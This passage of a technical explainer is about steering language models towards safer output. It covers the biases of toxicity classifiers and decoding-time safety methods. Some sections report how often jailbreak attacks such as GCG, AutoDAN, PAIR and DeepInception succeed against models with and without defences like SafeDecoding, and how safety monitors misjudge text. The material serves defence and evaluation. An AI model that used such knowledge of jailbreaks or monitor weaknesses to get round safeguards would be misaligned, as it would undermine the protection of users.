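In principle, a developer could also use the bias setting to run DExperts without any log-probabilities. They would run the expert and anti-expert on their own computer and send the weighted difference between the two models' logits as a bias for the next token. Only the initial truncation would be missing. The expert and anti-expert would have to share the commercial model's vocabulary, the commercial model would have to be able to continue partial answers, and each token would need a separate request. At GPT-6 Sol's standard prices, a 300-token answer to a 200-token prompt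 would cost about 21 cents instead of a third of a cent, before any discount for text the service has already processed.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and token biases made this way. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but gives no alternative for these two. The service also returns no error, so a developer who sends a list of banned tokens could easily believe that the ban is working.

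Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but they have since disappeared from newer models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and was told that this is intentional for all 3.x models. The change can also come without warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described requests that had worked until that day and then began to fail.

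An outside developer therefore can't run PPLM on any of these closed models, and can't run FUDGE or DExperts in their usual form on GPT-6 Astra, on Gemini 3.x or on Claude through the compatibility route. Fine-tuning Astra isn't an alternative, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as unsupported. The developer can still check the finished text and generate a new response if it fails, which works with any interface that returns text. For the check, OpenAI offers a setting that scores or blocks output with its own moderation model. The companies have full access to their own models and could use any of the four methods internally.

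A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has access to its logits, activations and vocabulary, so none of these restrictions apply. Renting the model from a hosting company gives less control. For example, the request format of Weights & Biases includes token biases and log-probabilities, which may be enough for simple bans and some output steering, but PPLM still requires direct access to the model.

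## Does a lower toxicity score mean safer text?

A lower toxicity score means safer text, but only up to a point. Human readers and classifiers both rate the output of detoxified models as less toxic. Once a method has removed most of the obvious abuse, though, much of the text that classifiers still flag is harmless. Detoxification also makes models worse at handling text by and about minority groups, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. Classifiers also often miss hostility that contains no insults.

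### Related labels for training and grading

Perspective, the classifier behind most of the scores so far, was trained on online comments that people had rated. PPLM's toxicity classifier and the two DExperts models, whose methods' outputs it scored, were also trained on rated comments, from Jigsaw's competition data. Jigsaw added the toxicity labels to the comments used for DExperts, according to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and the annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Perspective is built on data sets like this one.

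For DAPT, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective scores both to select the training documents and to grade the result. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and name DExperts as an example. That description fits Wang and colleagues' version of DExperts, which used a DAPT model as its expert, better than the original, which learned from human ratings.

A toxicity score overstates a method's success when the method and its grader make the same mistakes. If both wrongly classify a harmless phrase as toxic, the method avoids the phrase and the score improves, although the text is no safer. If both miss a hostile phrase, the method leaves it in and the grader doesn't count it. The BERT filter that Welbl and colleagues used only partly avoids this problem. They trained it on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors.

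### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues also had 49 people rate the text, using a version of Perspective's instructions. For each model or combination of methods, they prepared 300 continuations, and at least three people judged whether each one added to the toxicity of its prompt. High-scoring texts are rare after detoxification, so they included extra ones and corrected for this when calculating the averages.

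By these ratings, every method made the text less toxic on average, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as under Perspective. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores. The gap grew when methods were stronger or combined. After the strongest interventions, most of the high-scoring texts were false positives.

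This could happen even if Perspective's error rates never changed. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 4 percent of a model's texts are toxic, 77 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. If a method lowers the toxic share to 0.2 percent, only 14 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. The share of texts flagged falls by only 72 percent, while the share that are toxic falls by 95 percent. False positives can therefore make a method look less effective than it is. They also limit what further tuning can achieve, because most of the remaining improvement in the score would come from avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

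Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring texts from a heavily filtered model, including false positives such as a beer review (0.90) and an advertisement for music lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato" whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. Those letters may have raised the Perspective scores. The usual 20-token limit can cause a similar error by cutting off the last word, which could turn "assistant" into "ass".

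Other false positives involve the names of minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all continuations from the unfiltered model and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, it appeared in 30.2 percent of the high-scoring continuations. The share for "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. These shares can rise because other high-scoring text has disappeared, so they don't show that the filtered model mentioned either group more often. Perspective was also right about some of these texts. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent harmless and the rest unclear.

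Agreement between Perspective and the raters on individual texts depended on the method. For the unmodified model, the rank correlation was 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). It was 0.35 with the BERT filter, 0.17 when the model had also been trained on strictly filtered text, and 0.59 with PPLM. A low score may therefore be more trustworthy for some methods than for others.

### Text by and about minority groups

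Welbl and colleagues then used the loss per token to measure how well their models predicted existing text about different groups. The unfiltered model did almost equally well on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

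The filtering also raised the model's loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-Aligned English, the variety that researchers associate with white Americans. This widened an existing gap, since the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on African-American English and 4.77 on White-Aligned English.

These models were trained on filtered text, so the results don't show that steering has the same effect. For a filter that picks the best of four drafts, Welbl and colleagues found that the loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. This is weak evidence of fairness, because even a heavily biased filter can raise the loss only slightly.

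In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2 Medium (PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten drafts) by measuring perplexity on harmless tweets. The tweets in African-American English had equivalents in White-Aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the results. A third set, of 1,000 tweets, mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

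PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. DAPT and GeDi also raised perplexity disproportionately on African-American English and on the tweets with identity words. Xu and colleagues left the filter out of this test because it acts only on finished drafts.

Stronger steering made the gap between the dialects much larger. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so the ratio exaggerates the increase. The gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, roughly a fivefold increase.

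Perplexity on existing tweets also exaggerates how badly a steered model writes. With GeDi at its default strength of 30, this perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison. But when Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with its recommended settings, the text it generated had a perplexity of only 60.

The human ratings are therefore more informative about what users would see. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models continue each one for 30 tokens. For each comparison, three crowdworkers chose between plain GPT-2's continuation and a detoxified one. They judged all the methods less toxic than GPT-2, but all except DAPT less fluent.

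Continuations were consistently worse after prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for topic only half as often after these prompts as after White-Aligned ones. One prompt described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is too small to rank the methods precisely, but the human ratings and perplexity both point to a greater loss of quality for African-American English.

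Perspective is itself biased against African-American English. In Welbl and colleagues' sample, it scored 27.9 percent of the tweets in that dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in White-Aligned English. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability, measured with Perspective, was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-Aligned English. But human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10.

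### How the training data cause these effects

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, which help a classifier predict the labels but have nothing to do with what makes a text toxic. They give two reasons for these correlations. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately often in toxic text.

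The second problem can arise even when every label is correct. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Jigsaw team had audited its raters' labels for accuracy, but users still found that Perspective wrongly flagged comments with identity terms. A second audit found that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled "toxic". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that early versions of Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

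A steering method trained on the same comments can learn the same association and apply it at every step. If the DExperts anti-expert gives "gay" twice the probability that the expert does after a harmless opening, DExperts cuts the word's weight to a quarter at the usual steering strength of 2, and to an eighth at 3. A good pair of models might assign the word similar probabilities because the opening is harmless. Xu and colleagues tested neither DExperts nor FUDGE, so it is unclear how strongly either method avoids such words.

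### Would human raters, better data or milder steering help?

Human raters catch many of the grader's mistakes, but they also disagree with each other about toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' study, raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions didn't specify whether quoting an insult counts as toxic, or whether being rude about Nazis does. They also left out the reminders about race and dialect that earlier researchers had used to reduce bias against African-American English. The work is also unpleasant, and in a survey, 62 percent of the raters said at least once that it had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

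Better data can improve a classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and some of its most obvious errors disappeared. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) compared the original scores of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with new ones from February 2023. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Many other prompts that no longer scored as toxic contained words such as "black" and "white". The score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78.

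Retraining didn't remove all the biases. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still flagged too much text by and about LGBTQ people, and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one abusive word a score of 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. A better grader also doesn't fix a steering method already trained on biased data. Developers would need to retrain that method on data with enough harmless text in minority dialects and about minority groups.

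The easiest remedy is milder steering. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between groups grew with the strength of every method, and the strongest settings may add little safety. Welbl and colleagues saw such diminishing returns when they filtered training data. Dropping documents that scored above 0.1 lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.20 and barely changed the loss on the least toxic documents (from 2.30 to 2.32). A stricter limit of 0.05 lowered toxicity probability only to 0.17 but raised that loss to 2.47. Steering methods may show the same pattern, and developers could check by measuring the loss for each group at several strengths. But milder steering can't remove the gap that GPT-2 already had between the dialects.

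### A grader that changes

The retraining that improved Perspective also made older scores hard to compare with newer ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (they report 49). The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

A method can therefore seem to beat an older one simply because a later version of Perspective scored it. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent, which its developers compared with scores that Liu and colleagues had reported in 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after publication, the figure fell to 23.6 percent. Rescoring also lowered the figures for the older methods. Compared with the other methods, UDDIA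 now looked worse than before and DAPT looked better, while GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept almost the same relative positions.

The order that Liu and colleagues found among those four is therefore fairly reliable, but comparing a score from 2021 with one from 2025 is unreliable. Rescoring also changed the toxicity rankings on HELM, a large public benchmark of language models, when it was only about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

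The prompts need rescoring as well as the continuations, because researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues kept the old prompt labels, models appeared less toxic than when the team rescored everything, probably because the old labels put many mild prompts in the toxic group. The team advises researchers to publish their generated texts, record the date of every score, and rescore older texts before comparing methods.

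Rescoring text with Perspective will be impossible after December 31, when Jigsaw ends the service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. It offers no direct help with switching and names no successor, but says various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers can't use the archive to score the output of a new method. They point out that Detoxify, one possible replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and, according to its documentation, rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service runs on a remote model that can change, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open safety models, let the user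 define what counts as harmful, so results depend on how each research team words its definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores.

### Hostility without insults

Implicit hate speech attacks a group without slurs or open threats. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses it. Perspective may also have missed it in the ToxiGen test of DExperts. Newer classifiers and language models have difficulty detecting it too. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language-model moderators had only a limited ability to detect subtle hate speech and implicit racial and gender bias.

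Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested a particularly difficult form, in which the hostility lies in the argument. They started with openly hateful statements and had language models turn each one into a general principle and a claim about the group. One example combines "Groups that increase crime harm the community" with a claim that a certain group increases crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled. The set has 4,745 such texts about 28 groups.

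Hate speech classifiers, general language models and dedicated safety models all detected less of this reasoned hostility than of open hostility. Part of the drop may come from how Su and colleagues built the test. Their software discarded any candidate text that a safety filter flagged, so the remaining text was likely to be hard for similar filters to detect. Detection improved significantly when the researchers supplied the missing steps of the argument, which suggests that the systems had trouble inferring the conclusion.

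A steering method could replace insults with polite arguments for excluding a group and still get a lower toxicity score. A word filter, or an anti-expert trained mostly on crude abuse, would do little to prevent such arguments.

Language models are nevertheless likely replacements for Perspective, since they can apply a written definition and consider context. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already judged hateful or harmless. The model agreed with the human judgments on 86.4 percent of the texts. Most of its errors were false alarms. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. The test doesn't separate implicit from explicit hate, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-5-mini detects implicit hate.

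Overall, GPT-5-mini detected hateful text about as well as the best specialised classifier, with an F1 score of 0.865 compared with 0.864. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged. But GPT-5-mini's score varied widely by group, from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians. If a steering method affected texts about these groups differently, this uneven accuracy could make the method look better or worse than it is.

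GPT-5-mini disagreed with human labels most often on text from OPT, a Meta model without instruction tuning. It disagreed on 28.9 percent of OPT's texts and on 36 percent of a new sample of 100, mostly because it labelled harmless texts as hateful. The GPT-2 models in the steering experiments are more like OPT than like a modern assistant, so GPT-5-mini might also overestimate the toxicity of their output. Its labels may still be good enough to compare methods. Becker and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges preserved the ranking of models even though their labels could not replace human ones. Researchers would need to check a sample of each method's output by hand before relying on such a ranking, because methods that change the style of the text may also change the judge's error rate.

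## How are these ideas used on instruction-tuned models?

Researchers now steer instruction-tuned assistants to make their answers safe without making them less helpful. They have turned FUDGE's prediction of how a text will end into a general method, and have kept the expert from DExperts as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### From non-toxic text to safe and helpful answers

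A toxicity score misses much of the danger from an assistant, because a model can politely explain how to pick pockets without using an offensive word. Excessive refusal is also a failure, since an assistant that refuses every request is safe but useless.

Researchers therefore judge whole answers, often with human preferences as the guide. The data set they use most is HH-RLHF (the first two letters stand for "helpful" and "harmless"). As Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) describe in *ARGS*, it has 112,000 training examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a crowdworker's choice between them. A reward model learns from such pairs to give any answer a score $r$. Training maximises

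$$\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The result is a number that can combine helpfulness and safety, whereas the classifiers in FUDGE and PPLM estimate the probability of an attribute.

### Value functions and the KL penalty

FUDGE's predictor estimates the value function, which for safety is

$$V(x_{1:t}) = p(\text{safe} \mid x_{1:t})$$

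With a reward model, $V$ is instead the expected reward of the finished answer. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that training FUDGE with a squared-error loss also leads towards this function, again provided that the base model generated the training texts.

The value function doesn't determine how strongly to steer. Mudgal and colleagues settle that with a trade-off: the next-token distribution $q$ should have a high average value but stay close to the base model's distribution $p$. They maximise

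$$\lambda \sum_v q(v)\,V(v) \;-\; \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $V(v)$ is the value after adding token $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

$$-\sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}/Z} \;+\; \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}$$

The sum is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the best choice is

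$$q(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}$$

In the neighbour example, the values after the four words are 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the probabilities become 0.48, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.05, and 84 percent of sentences would end non-toxic. With $\lambda = 5$, the probabilities become 0.601, 0.388, 0.010 and 0.001, and the share rises to 96 percent. FUDGE multiplies by $V$ itself, so it gives zero probability to a word that is certain to lead to a toxic sentence, whereas the exponential never rules a word out. When values lie between 0 and 1, the worst word loses at most a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ relative to the best, so a small $\lambda$ has little effect.

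### Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS

Controlled Decoding samples from this formula directly. Mudgal and colleagues train its value estimator either as FUDGE does or from the rule that a prefix's value equals the average value of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. They tested both versions on a small Google model, PaLM 2 XXS. Steering each token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. Drawing several blocks of tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better, and longer blocks generally improved results, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried. But neither version matched best-of-K, which draws K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

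Weak value estimates are a likely reason. In tests by Mudgal and colleagues, the estimators correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. Choosing block by block does save computation when the reward is easy to predict. In a test that rewarded only length, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers.

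ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text instead of a value function. At each step it takes the $k$ most likely tokens, adds $w$ times the reward to the base model's score for each, and either picks the token with the highest total or samples according to the totals. If the base model's score is a logit, sampling at temperature 1 has the same form as Controlled Decoding, with the reward in place of $V$.

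Papers describe ARGS differently, and the difference can change which word is chosen. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes it as adding the reward to raw logits, while *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* describes it as adding the value to probabilities. Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 0.40 and a value of 0.70, and an odd one has a probability of 0.01 and a value of 1.00. With $w = 1.5$, adding to the probabilities gives 1.45 for the sensible word and 1.51 for the odd one, so the odd word scores higher. Adding to the logarithms of the probabilities gives 0.13 and −3.11, so the sensible word scores higher.

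Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward on HH-RLHF by 19.6 percent over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided the decoding and scored the output. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding in 64 percent of comparisons and at least as good as nucleus sampling in 55 percent. Both figures include ties, so the 55 percent doesn't show that ARGS beat nucleus sampling more often than it lost.

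Cascade reward sampling (CARDS), described by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, builds an answer one segment at a time. The base model generates text until its prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, which usually happens where a new unit of meaning begins. A reward model then scores the text so far. If the score $r$ reaches a target $\tau$, CARDS keeps the segment. If not, it keeps the segment with probability $e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the tolerance for low scores, and otherwise discards it and samples another. The target rises as the answer grows.

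The next table shows the cost of answers of up to 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Method | Base-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

Best of 20 should take about 20 times as long as a single unsteered answer, so ARGS is roughly 20 times slower than no steering here. Khanov and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.9 times, using different models and 10 candidates per token instead of 40.

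CARDS improved safety only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 100 to 93 percent for LLaMA and from 71 to 63 percent for Mistral 7B. The reward for Mistral's answers to HH-RLHF prompts rose from 5.05 to 12.49, but GPT-4's rating of them rose only from 7.05 to 7.65. Much of the gain in reward may therefore come from quirks of the reward model.

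Researchers disagree about whether a reward model can evaluate unfinished text at all. Li and colleagues find a strong correlation between the reward for their segments and the reward for the full answer. *TreeBoN* (2024) finds little correlation for answers longer than 128 tokens when the reward model scores only the first third, even if that third ends at a natural break.

### Filtering tokens by value

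All these methods can change an answer that would have been safe anyway. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* calls this an unnecessary intervention and tries to limit how often it happens. Its method replaces the exponential with a cutoff $c$:

$$p_c(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z_c & \text{if } V(v) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z_c$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. This is the banning rule with a list that changes at every step, and it resembles the cutoff in C-FUDGE. Among all distributions that avoid tokens below the cutoff, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

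With $c = 0.5$, the neighbour is "friendly" with probability 0.571 and "quiet" with probability 0.429, and 96.7 percent of sentences end up non-toxic. The two words keep their original ratio of 4 to 3, whereas the exponential with $\lambda = 5$ shifts the ratio towards "friendly".

If the values are exact, the filter never lowers the chance of a safe answer. It also always leaves at least one permitted token once the prefix has a value of at least $c$, because the prefix's value is the average of the next tokens' values, which can't all be below their average.

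### The bound on unnecessary interventions

The filter interferes with a safe answer only if the answer's value drops below $c$ at some point along the way. Write $p_0$ for the chance that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely. The share of safe answers affected is then at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\;\middle|\;\text{safe}\right]$$

where the average is over the prompts of safe answers. The proof tracks how much more likely the current prefix is in unsafe answers than in safe ones. This ratio starts at 1. Averaged over safe answers, its next value always equals its current one, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one pound and can't go into debt reaches $L$ pounds with probability at most $1/L$, or the average would exceed one pound. This is Ville's inequality. A value below $c$ corresponds to a ratio above $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$,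 and substituting that for $L$ gives the bound.

For the neighbour prompt, $p_0$ is 0.739, so a cutoff of 0.5 affects at most 35.3 percent of non-toxic sentences. This bound is loose: if the word after the first choice settles the outcome, the actual figure is 8.4 percent, nearly all of it "total stranger". The bound is useless for dangerous prompts because it can exceed 100 percent. If the model answers safely only one time in ten, the bound at the same cutoff is 900 percent.

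The bound also assumes exact values, but real estimates are quite inaccurate. The estimator in these tests is a three-layer network that reads the base model's hidden state. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the data set and the position in the answer. With errors this large, the expected value of the ratio no longer stays constant from one step to the next.

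To fix this, the researchers calibrate the cutoff on real answers. They let the base model answer a separate set of prompts, keep the safe answers and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest cutoff that would have interfered with no more than a set share, α, of these answers. (This α is unrelated to the steering strength in DExperts.) With 860 safe answers and α = 0.25, at most 214 may have a lowest value below the cutoff.

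This conformal calibration keeps the rate of unnecessary interventions at or below α on average, however poor the estimator is, as long as new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It doesn't guarantee how many unsafe answers the filter will prevent, and a poor estimator gives less protection because it forces a lower cutoff.

### The sampling algorithm

For each token, the software does the following:

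1. It draws one token from the base model's distribution, appends it to the prefix and estimates the value.
2. If the estimate is at least $c$, it keeps the token and moves on.
3. If not, it draws 39 more candidates and keeps the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, it falls back on the candidate with the highest estimated value.

The software never has to score the whole vocabulary, and it usually scores only one token per step. The fallback allows generation to continue, but it also allows tokens that score below the cutoff.

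### How well the filter worked

The table shows results on HH-RLHF prompts, for which 84 percent of the unsteered model's answers were harmless.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Fallback rate | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
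| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

Safety didn't improve at α = 0.05, the setting that interferes least with safe answers. It improved at settings that changed more than a third of all answers. Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted any answer that complied with the request as helpful, even when the request was for help with a crime.

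In a direct comparison, harmlessness on HH-RLHF rose from 0.84 to 0.935 with the filter and to 0.905 with Controlled Decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts, it rose from 0.76 to 0.935 with the filter and to 0.795 with Controlled Decoding. Judging by the standard errors, each data set had about 200 prompts, so the filter's lead over Controlled Decoding could easily be chance on HH-RLHF but is too large to be chance on PKU-SafeRLHF.

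The settings make the second result less impressive. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter ran at α = 0.85, which *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* advises against because it preserves so little of the base model's behaviour. Only 11.6 percent of answers stayed the same. Controlled Decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five strengths tried elsewhere in the paper. At that strength, a token certain to lead to a safe answer gains only 22 percent in relative probability over one certain to lead to an unsafe answer. The researchers chose the settings to match a condition in one of their proofs, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would rank at their best settings.

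Over the full range of settings, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods at a given level of safety, with no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. It kept answers much closer to the base model's, but that measure favours a method that reuses the base model's random draws. A different answer is also not necessarily a worse one, since two ordinary runs of an unsteered model produce different answers too.

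Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both labelled the value estimator's training data and judged the results, so the same mistakes in both steps could inflate the filter's score. The researchers agreed with its labels in 256 of 280 cases, after adjusting its instructions to improve agreement. The instructions tell the model to count any slur as unsafe, even one the answer quotes to condemn it.

When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model went on to advise careful planning, while the filtered answer turned to jewellery appraisal. But the filter made the answer worse when a user asked about making a crack pipe. The base model's reply was mostly a warning, while the filtered one went on to describe how people build such pipes.

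Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a stronger guarantee in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, tracks how much of a safety limit the answer has used up, and they prove that an exact solution to the resulting planning problem is safe with a probability approaching one. As with value filtering, the proof covers an ideal version of the method, and "safe" means safe according to the safety measure.

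### Safety experts

SafeDecoding, introduced in *SafeDecoding* (2024), adapts the expert from DExperts to jailbreaks. The expert is a copy of the assistant with extra safety training. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, give the rule as

$$\tilde{p}(v) = p(v) + \alpha\,\big(p^+(v) - p(v)\big)$$

where $p^+$ is the expert's distribution. The base model takes the place of the anti-expert, and the rule combines probabilities, not logits. With α between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average. Suppose a jailbreak has made the base model start with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 5 percent of the time, while the expert's figures are 2 and 95 percent. At α = 0.9, the answer starts with "Sure" 10.8 percent of the time and with "I" 86 percent of the time.

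The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell sharply for Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety training, and also for the safer Llama 2 chat model:

| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

As with PPLM's triggers, the figures don't show how well the defence would work against prompts optimised for the steered model. Running the expert for every token would roughly double the computation, since the expert is as large as the base model. Steering only the first few tokens takes much less computation and may be enough when the start of the response determines whether the model refuses.

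Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by using a much smaller expert, for example one with 1.1 billion parameters for Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion. Their software adds up the disagreement between the two models from step to step, giving less weight to older disagreement, and corrects a token only when the total passes a threshold. The threshold limits how often the expert changes a token, but the expert still has to run at every step to measure the disagreement. Before the answer begins, the base model rates how risky the prompt is, and the software sets α to 0.9 or 0.1 based on that rating. Shen and colleagues found little room for improvement on Qwen3, which already resisted most of the attacks.

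*SafeInfer* (2024) steers a model in two steps. It uses examples of safe answers to shift the model's hidden states, then adjusts the choice of tokens towards a safer distribution. The first author's thesis (Banerjee, 2025, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*) also describes the work and includes HarmEval, a test of about 550 questions in 11 categories of prohibited content. Attack success and refusals of harmless requests were both lowest at a medium steering strength of about 0.5, and both rose when steering was stronger.

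### Classifiers that stop an answer midway

A classifier can also check the answer as the model writes it and stop it when the risk gets too high. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system. Its output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it is effectively a value function. Together with a second classifier that checks the prompt, it raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

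Stopping and filtering can use the same estimate. The bound on unnecessary interventions applies to both, because a safe answer triggers either one only if its value falls below the cutoff. A false alarm is worse when the software stops the answer, because the user loses the rest of it, whereas a filter picks another word. A stopping rule therefore needs a lower cutoff or a better classifier.

When filtering rejects a token, it searches up to 39 others for one that the estimator accepts, and some of those will pass because the estimator is wrong about them. This may have happened with the crack pipe, although one example can't prove it. A classifier that only stops answers doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't select text for its ability to pass.

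Detecting unsafe answers early seems feasible. The value estimator in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one about 95 percent of the time from the first quarter of the text, and 96 percent from the last quarter. As with other early predictors, this is better evidence for using the estimator to decide when to stop generating than for using it to choose between two words.

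### Long reasoning and tool use

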